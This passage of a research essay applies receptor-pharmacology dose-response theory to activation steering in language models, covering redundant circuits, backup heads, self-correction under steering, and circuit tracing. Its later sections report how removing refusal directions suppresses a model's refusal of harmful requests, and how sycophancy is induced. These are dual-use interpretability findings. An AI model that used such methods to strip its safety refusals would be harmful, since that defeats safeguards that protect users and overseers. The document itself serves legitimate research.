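The ratio is the same at every level of response, so on a logarithmic dose axis the whole curve shifts right without changing its slope or ceiling. Schild could therefore measure an antagonist's affinity without knowing how the tissue turns occupancy into a response.

An irreversible antagonist permanently disables the receptors it binds to. Robert Furchgott used such drugs, the haloalkylamines, to disable some of a tissue's receptors. The agonist's curve first moved to the right, and its slope and ceiling fell only when he disabled more receptors, which confirmed that the tissue had a receptor reserve.

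In the operational model, a competitive antagonist multiplies K_A by the dose ratio without changing τ. An irreversible antagonist multiplies τ by the fraction of receptors it leaves available, and K_A stays the same. The table compares a competitive antagonist that gives a dose ratio of 10 to an irreversible one that leaves 10% of the receptors available, again with a K_A of 100.

| Treatment | EC50 and ceiling, τ = 10 | EC50 and ceiling, τ = 1,000 |
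|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1, 91% | 0.10, 99.9% |
| Competitive antagonist | 91, 91% | 1.0, 99.9% |
| Irreversible antagonist | 50, 50% | 0.99, 99.0% |

The two treatments look different with the weaker agonist but the same with the stronger one. A rightward shift with an unchanged ceiling is therefore not enough to identify a competitive antagonist if the tissue may have a large reserve. Higher doses can distinguish the two types of antagonist, because a competitive one keeps shifting the curve while an irreversible one eventually lowers the ceiling.

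A partial agonist can act as a competitive antagonist. In large excess, it displaces a full agonist from the receptors and lowers the response to its own ceiling.

### What a single curve leaves open

An Emax curve that starts from zero has two parameters, its ceiling and EC50, but the operational model has three unknowns. Different combinations of affinity, efficacy and system maximum can therefore produce the same curve. Each row below gives a ceiling of 80 and an EC50 of 1.

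| E_m | τ | K_A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 |
| 160 | 1 | 2 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

More precise measurements of the same curve wouldn't help. Jakubík, Randáková and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem in *Applications and limitations of fitting of the operational model*, using simulated data for a drug with a τ of 10, with 13 concentrations and 3% noise. Fitting the model to that one curve gave a τ of 10.3 with a standard deviation of about 8.5 million. The estimate was close to the true value only because the search had started there. Fitting the curve together with four others that shared its E_m and K_A gave a τ of 10.6 with a standard deviation of 2.0.

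The extra curves can come from the same tissue after an irreversible antagonist has destroyed some of its receptors. Buchwald (2022), in *Quantification of receptor binding from response data obtained at different receptor levels*, gives formulas for calculating the surviving share of receptors, q, and the affinity from two such curves. With M for the ceiling, and primes marking the values after the treatment, they are

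$$q = \frac{M'/EC_{50}'}{M/EC_{50}} \qquad\qquad K_A = \frac{M\,EC_{50}' - M'\,EC_{50}}{M - M'}$$

For the drug whose τ falls from 10 to 5, they correctly return a q of one half and a K_A of 100. But the formula for K_A divides by the difference between the ceilings, which is less than 8 points here. An error of 2 points either way in the second ceiling would change the estimate to 81 or 133. If the treatment had left only 10% of the receptors, the same error would give 96 or 105, so the estimate is more reliable when the treatment destroys enough receptors to lower the ceiling clearly.

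If the ceiling doesn't fall, the formula divides by zero. Experiments on adenosine receptors came close to this, because the one treatment they used didn't lower the ceiling for any of the three agonists. In *The flexibility of SABRE, a new quantitative receptor function model*, Buchwald (2025) calls such data particularly challenging to fit.

The method has worked in rabbit heart, where two doses of an irreversible antagonist raised the EC50 of oxotremorine-M about threefold and sixfold. The three curves gave a K_A of 4.5 micromolar, close to the 4.0 micromolar measured in a separate binding experiment. The surviving share of receptors was less certain. Two fitting procedures gave 29% and 41% after the lower dose, though both gave 6% after the higher dose.

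Some assays have no suitable irreversible antagonist. In *A Complementary Scale of Biased Agonism for Agonists with Differing Maximal Responses*, Burgueño, Pujol and colleagues (2017) measured opioid drugs at seven levels of receptor loss for one signalling pathway. For another pathway they had no such antagonist, so they set E_m to the ceiling of a full agonist, Damgo, and estimated τ and K_A for the partial agonists. This method works only for drugs whose ceilings are clearly below the full agonist's, and it assumes that the full agonist reaches the system's maximum. If the full agonist reached only 80% of that maximum, a drug with a ceiling at 40% of the maximum would appear to have a τ of 1 instead of 0.67. Removing receptors avoids that assumption and, unlike the second method, can measure a full agonist's receptor reserve.

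### Affinity that depends on efficacy

Even a good estimate of K_A doesn't show how tightly the drug first attaches to the receptor. Higham and Colquhoun (2024), in *The affinity–efficacy problem*, explain why with a mechanism that del Castillo and Katz proposed in 1957. The drug binds to an inactive receptor, which can then switch to an active shape. Let K be the constant for the binding step alone, and let s be the ratio of active to inactive receptors among those that hold the drug. The drug then fills half of the receptors at a concentration of

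$$\frac{K}{1+s}$$

Receptors that switch to the active shape can't release the drug until they switch back, so a drug that activates receptors well also stays on them longer. With a K of 100 nanomolar, the concentration needed to fill half the receptors is 50 nanomolar when s is 1, 4.8 when s is 20, and 0.1 when s is 1,000. In a binding experiment, the drug with an s of 1,000 would appear to have 500 times the affinity of the drug with an s of 1, although their initial binding is equally strong.

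Higham and Colquhoun conclude that the methods of Stephenson, Furchgott, and Black and Leff can at best find this combined constant. So far, only recordings from single ion channels have separated the two steps, because they directly show the share of time a channel is open.

Binding experiments can also measure the wrong form of the receptor. Jakubík and colleagues made hamster cell lines with different numbers of muscarinic receptors. As the model predicts, cells with more receptors had higher ceilings and lower EC50s. But the agonists' binding constants were 100 to 1,000 times their EC50s. Ratios that large would imply a τ of 100 to 1,000 and nearly identical ceilings in all the cell lines, whereas the measured ceilings clearly differed. The agonists had bound only to the inactive form in the binding experiments, so Jakubík and colleagues estimated K_A from the response curves instead.

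## Can a steering ceiling reveal redundant or distributed circuits?

A low ceiling can't by itself show how many circuits a behaviour depends on, because at least six simpler causes can also produce a low ceiling. It is more informative if the experimenter also tries to suppress the behaviour, then removes part of a circuit and measures the curve again. Pharmacologists do something similar when they destroy receptors to measure receptor reserve. Steering researchers have done parts of this experiment, but none of the studies described here has done all of it.

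A behaviour may depend on several pathways, chains of components that each carry part of the signal from the prompt to the output. A steering vector may push on only some of them. If so, the dose-response curve would level off below the full effect once those pathways have contributed all they can.

This requires each pathway to have a limited capacity, and there is some evidence that parts of a model do. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values between and beyond those they take for the two statements, then measured the contributions of later components. The contributions changed almost linearly between the two natural values and levelled off beyond them.

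### When either pathway is enough, and when the behaviour needs both

Suppose two pathways contribute to a behaviour, and each is independently active in 90% of answers. If either one is enough, the behaviour is missing only when both are inactive, which happens in 1% of answers. If the behaviour needs both, it appears in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers. The table shows what happens when steering completely silences one pathway or switches it fully on. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a rare behaviour, with each pathway active in 10% of answers.

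| Steering of one pathway | Either is enough, 90% active | Needs both, 90% active | Either is enough, 10% active | Needs both, 10% active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 19% | 1% |
| Silenced | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Fully on | 100% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

If either of two pathways can produce a behaviour, a vector that reaches only one of them can induce the behaviour every time but can't fully suppress it. If the behaviour needs both pathways, the same vector can suppress it completely but can't induce it every time, so a low ceiling for induction is evidence against this kind of redundancy. Redundancy appears as a high floor under suppression, so detecting it requires testing suppression as well as induction.

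*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an asymmetry between breaking and restoring parts of a network. If either of two components is enough to produce the output, breaking one has no effect, but restoring one in a broken network brings the output back. If the output needs both, breaking either one destroys it, and restoring only one does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third case, in which the components' contributions sum. It proves that breaking parts can miss components when either is enough, while restoring parts can miss components when both are needed.

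Summed contributions are probably the best model of a distributed circuit. Suppose the unsteered log-odds are −4, which is a rate of 2%, and each of two pathways can add at most 3. Driving one pathway as hard as possible raises the rate to 27%, and driving both raises it to 88%. Silencing one pathway when both are fully active lowers the rate to 27% again. A vector that reaches only one pathway therefore has a partial effect, whether it drives that pathway or silences it.

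### Backups and counterweights

Models contain components that compensate for one another. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported that when they knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another increased its effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured individual attention heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens. They found this self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete, so removing a head still changed the output slightly.

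*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single removal can be misleading. It studied how GPT-2 small continues "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the right name, but removing them changed the gap between the logits of the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

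Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Their method therefore removes the main heads first, then ranks every other head by how much this increases the effect of removing it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads instead, chosen to do similar damage, gave a score of 0.40, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

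Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 responded in proportion to the change in the main neurons. They therefore dispute the idea that backups stay at their resting level until the main signal falls below some threshold and then switch on. Most of the 68 (52) were counterweights, which oppose the verdict more strongly as the main signal grows and less strongly as it weakens. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight went from lowering the verdict's margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. Of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit, seven also responded in proportion, and all seven were counterweights.

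Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two further doses with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. This is good evidence of a gradual response over the natural range, though other smooth curves might predict those responses equally well. Gong and colleagues compared only two states, with and without the main heads, so their results fit either account.

A proportional counterweight lowers a steering vector's potency without changing its efficacy, so it affects a different parameter than a missing pathway does. Suppose each unit of dose directly adds 1 to the log-odds and the counterweight subtracts 0.4. The net slope is 0.6, so the half-maximal dose is two thirds higher than it would be without the counterweight, but the ceiling is the same.

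### Simpler causes of a low ceiling

A steering ceiling may appear because the readout is already near its maximum. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, steered three models toward eight personality tendencies from Jungian psychology. They scored each tendency from 0 to 100 with a questionnaire that the steered model filled in. No score rose by more than 10.8 points, while the largest fall was 45.4 points. The unsteered scores were already between 64 and 90, which probably explains much of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-8B started at 73 for introverted feeling and gained less than 2 of the 27 points available. To check for a capped readout, the experimenter can plot log-odds or switch to prompts on which the unsteered model rarely shows the behaviour.

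Some prompts may also respond fully to steering while others don't respond at all. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's refusal of harmful requests from its refusal of harmless ones when it is instructed to refuse everything. Removing a direction that controls refusal of harmful requests barely reduces the instructed refusals. On a test set that mixes the two, the average refusal rate would level off partway down, as it would if every prompt had a backup pathway. Fitting a separate curve to each prompt would show which ones respond.

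A poor vector can make a concept look impossible to steer. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B, including fears, moods and areas of expertise. Earlier methods had successfully steered fewer than half of them, but the new method steered about 95%. It builds each vector from the tokens that attend most to the words describing the concept, and also uses attention to weight the examples and choose the layers.

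Much of the improvement came from the choice of token. The success rate for fears ranged from 9% to 75%, depending on which of four tokens at the end of the prompt supplied the activations. No token was best for everything. The marker that opens the header of the assistant's turn worked for 75% of fears and 73% of moods, while the marker that closes the header worked for 10% of fears and 99% of moods.

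These are percentages of concepts, so they aren't ceilings. But if a concept fails with one token and works with another, the first failure wasn't evidence about the model's circuits. Researchers can check for this by extracting the vector again from other tokens, layers and examples, keeping the version with the highest ceiling, and measuring it on new prompts. This would also reveal an unstable vector like the one bamdad found in Mistral.

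Normalisation fixes the output at very large doses, so it is unlikely to explain a curve that levels off at a dose of a tenth of the activation's length while the answers still depend on the question.

Scores can also stop rising early because the output becomes incoherent. Zai and colleagues stopped increasing the dose once fewer than 80% of the questionnaires were readable. Their highest scores may therefore mark where the model stopped following instructions, while the tendency was still rising. Wang and colleagues counted refusal suppression as successful only if the answer was coherent. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing three or five directions at once lowered this success score because the text got worse. Plotting coherence as a separate curve reveals both problems.

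### Recovery during generation

A model may also start to show the behaviour and then correct itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain 38 everyday and technical topics while steering the models toward unrelated concepts. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many directions, each ideally standing for one concept. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by describing body positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still on.

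The researchers set the dose for each direction so that first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another model judged whether each answer contained a restart and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, restarted and improved in less than 1% of theirs. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

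McKenzie and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model and identified 26 autoencoder directions that respond differently to relevant and mismatched answers. Switching these off during steering cut the restart rate by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and barely changed the quality of first attempts. Switching off random directions with similar activity did not reduce successful restarts. The 26 directions therefore contribute to self-correction, but most restarts still happened when they were switched off.

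The text itself seems to trigger many of the restarts. When an unsteered copy of the model received the off-topic opening of a steered answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. The improvement after a correction is harder to explain. Steered answers scored 8.7 for relevance with no relevant text to continue from, 30.4 after a relevant passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction of the same length. The presence of relevant text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

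Visible recovery is too rare to explain a very low ceiling. Even if every successful restart counted as an answer without the steered behaviour, Llama-3.3-70B's ceiling would fall by only about 4 percentage points. When the prompt also told the model to stop whenever it noticed itself going off-topic, successful restarts rose to 14.8%, so the ceiling could fall by about 15 points. These figures leave out silent recoveries, which the judge could not detect reliably.

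Restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated dose and grew less common above it, as the text became incoherent. Recovery should therefore lower the middle of a steering curve more than the top. An experimenter can check for recovery by scoring the beginning and end of each answer separately. A behaviour that fades while the dose stays constant suggests recovery.

### What circuit tracing has found

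Circuit tracing can show which connections carry a vector's effect. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, did this for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. They treated the model as a network of components and looked for a small set of connections after the steered layer that would be enough to transmit the steering.

For refusal, 8,000 of 194,117 connections (4.1%) were enough to preserve 93% of the steering effect. Steering lowered the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1% in the full model, and to 9.4% when only those connections could transmit the effect. Blocking them and leaving the rest open brought the refusal rate back to 98.4%. A random set of the same size transmitted none of the effect, and blocking it made little difference.

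The blocking result is more useful for the redundancy hypothesis. If a backup route outside the set could carry the steering alone, blocking the set would have left some of the effect. The set may still contain several parallel routes, because 8,000 connections are far more than a single chain would need.

In the sycophancy experiment, 2,998 connections transmitted almost all of the steering effect, but sycophancy itself seems to have a broader source. The researchers instructed the model either to flatter or not to flatter, and copied parts of its internal state from one run into the other. Copying only the component along the steering direction removed 30% of the shift in preference between a sycophantic and a normal answer. Copying everything except that component removed 49%, and copying the whole state removed 81%. Most of what the instruction changed was therefore outside the steering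 direction. A ceiling measured with this vector would describe the pathways through which the vector acts, which may be only some of those that normally produce sycophancy in the model.

Refusal came closer to relying on a single route. When the researchers removed earlier connections that build up the refusal direction, then restored only the component along that direction, they recovered 94% of the lost log-odds.

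Different vectors can also act through the same pathway, so two vectors that point in different directions are not evidence of two pathways. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that refusal vectors made by different methods converge on similar pathways, which require about 10% of the model's connections. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, several distinct directions controlled the refusal of harmful requests about equally well, and adding more directions brought little improvement.

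Refusal of harmless requests gave a different result. Wang and colleagues extracted up to five directions from pairs of refusing and helpful answers, and tested both inducing and suppressing refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, success at inducing refusal stopped improving after about three directions, but removing even five did not reliably suppress refusal. We would expect this pattern if any one of several pathways were enough to produce refusal. It is weak evidence for redundancy, though, because the researchers tuned the method for inducing refusal on separate prompts but used a default setting for suppressing it. The extracted directions may also capture the wording of a refusal and miss the earlier computation that leads to it.

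### Several layers, and differences between models

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) proposes steering at several layers at once, partly because later layers might undo a push at a single layer. Of the nine methods it compared on sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B, only its multi-layer method clearly reduced sycophancy without ruining the text. The reduction was small: the probability of the sycophantic answer fell by 0.057. On refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, the multi-layer method had a large effect and a single-layer vector had almost none, but the two vectors came from different comparisons, so the number of layers may not explain the difference.

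Other results in the paper suggest that steering does not generally need several layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single-layer version of the same method reduced sycophancy by 0.193, compared with 0.128 for the full version, and harmed fluency less. In Gemma, at a fixed strength per layer, the reduction in toxicity rose from 0.040 with one layer to 0.086 with four. But steering at more layers also increases the total dose, so a larger dose at one layer might have done the same. To show that extra layers raise the ceiling, an experimenter would have to increase the single-layer dose until its effect levels off, then add the other layers.

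Models also differ in how far steering can move them. In the study by Zai and colleagues, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 33 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 25 for Gemma-3-4B and 16 for Qwen3-8B. Extroverted thinking had the narrowest range of the eight tendencies in Llama (11.6 points) and the widest in Qwen (25.0 points), so a tendency's range depends on the model. Qwen's smaller average range doesn't show that it spreads these tendencies over more pathways, because the three models also had different vectors and baselines, and the doses they tolerated varied from about a twentieth of the activation's length in Gemma to half of it in Llama.

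### An experiment modelled on receptor inactivation

A more direct test would be to measure a full steering curve, weaken one pathway, measure the curve again, and then add a second vector. The table gives a simple model's predictions. In the model, vector A can activate each pathway it reaches in up to 90% of answers, and in half as many at a dose of 10. Vector B can activate pathway 2 in up to 90% of answers. If A doesn't reach pathway 2, that pathway is inactive in the either-is-enough case and active in half of answers in the needs-both case. Each cell gives the ceiling, followed by the EC50 where A alone has one.

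| Arrangement | A reaches | Intact | Pathway 1 at half strength | Pathway 1 removed | Ceiling with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Both | 99%, 4.7 | 94.5%, 6.6 | 90%, 10 | 99% |
| Either is enough | Pathway 1 | 90%, 10 | 45%, 10 | 0% | 99% |
| Needs both | Both | 81%, 24 | 40.5%, 24 | 0% | 81% |
| Needs both | Pathway 1 | 45%, 10 | 22.5%, 10 | 0% | 81% |

Only the first row behaves like a tissue with a receptor reserve. In that row, removing one pathway more than doubles EC50 but lowers the ceiling by only 9 percentage points. In the other rows, weakening pathway 1 halves the ceiling and leaves EC50 unchanged. The last row can be identified by adding B, which raises the ceiling from 45% to 81% because B supplies the pathway that A can't reach.

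If B acts on the same pathway as A, adding B works like a larger dose of A, so EC50 falls and the ceiling stays the same. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this would often happen with two refusal vectors. Weakening a counterweight would also lower EC50 without changing the ceiling. If the low ceiling came from a capped readout, B couldn't raise it. If it came from a mixture of prompts, B might raise the average by affecting prompts that A didn't, so the experimenter would need to look at each prompt before concluding that the two pathways work together within a single answer.

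But an unchanged ceiling with a higher EC50 isn't enough to establish a reserve. Suppose a single pathway raises the log-odds linearly without limit. Halving its strength doubles EC50, but the percentage still approaches 100%. The log-odds in this case never plateau, whereas those in the first row of the table do, and their plateau drops from 4.6 to 2.2 when pathway 1 is removed. The experiment therefore needs to measure log-odds at doses high enough to show whether they level off.

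Weakening a pathway by a known amount is hard. Experimenters often replace a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another prompt. Ahmad and colleagues show that these replacements remove different amounts of signal, and that the amount can vary from prompt to prompt. Experimenters could instead move the output by measured fractions toward its value on a matched prompt that does not produce the behaviour. This would weaken the pathway by several known amounts, like a series of doses of an irreversible antagonist.

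Removing pathway 1 may also change the curve very little because backup components take over, as they did in GPT-2 small. The experimenter could then use Gong and colleagues' method to find components that matter more once pathway 1 is gone, and measure a third curve with those removed too. Removing an equal number of random components is too weak a control, because most components do little. Gong and colleagues matched their control sets for damage to the behaviour, change in the model's output, and depth in the network.

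Each curve needs its own baseline and coherence limit, because removing a pathway may make the behaviour rarer before any steering, which by itself raises EC50, or may make the text incoherent at doses that did not do so in the intact model. The same measurements should then be repeated for suppression, where the predictions for the two arrangements are swapped. Runs with A and B together need the double-dose controls from the test of additivity in log-odds.

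Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu combined two sycophancy directions, using one dose of each. The first closed 54.5% of the gap between flattering and non-flattering instructions, the second closed 21.0%, and the two together closed 74.9%. The effects nearly add up, as they might if the pathways were separate. But neither single-direction figure is a ceiling. In another experiment, they applied the second direction to the prompt as well, and the average sycophancy score fell from 80.2 to 38.7. The non-flattering instruction gave a score of about 23, so the second direction alone closed well over half of the gap. Its earlier 21.0% reflected where and how strongly they had applied it.
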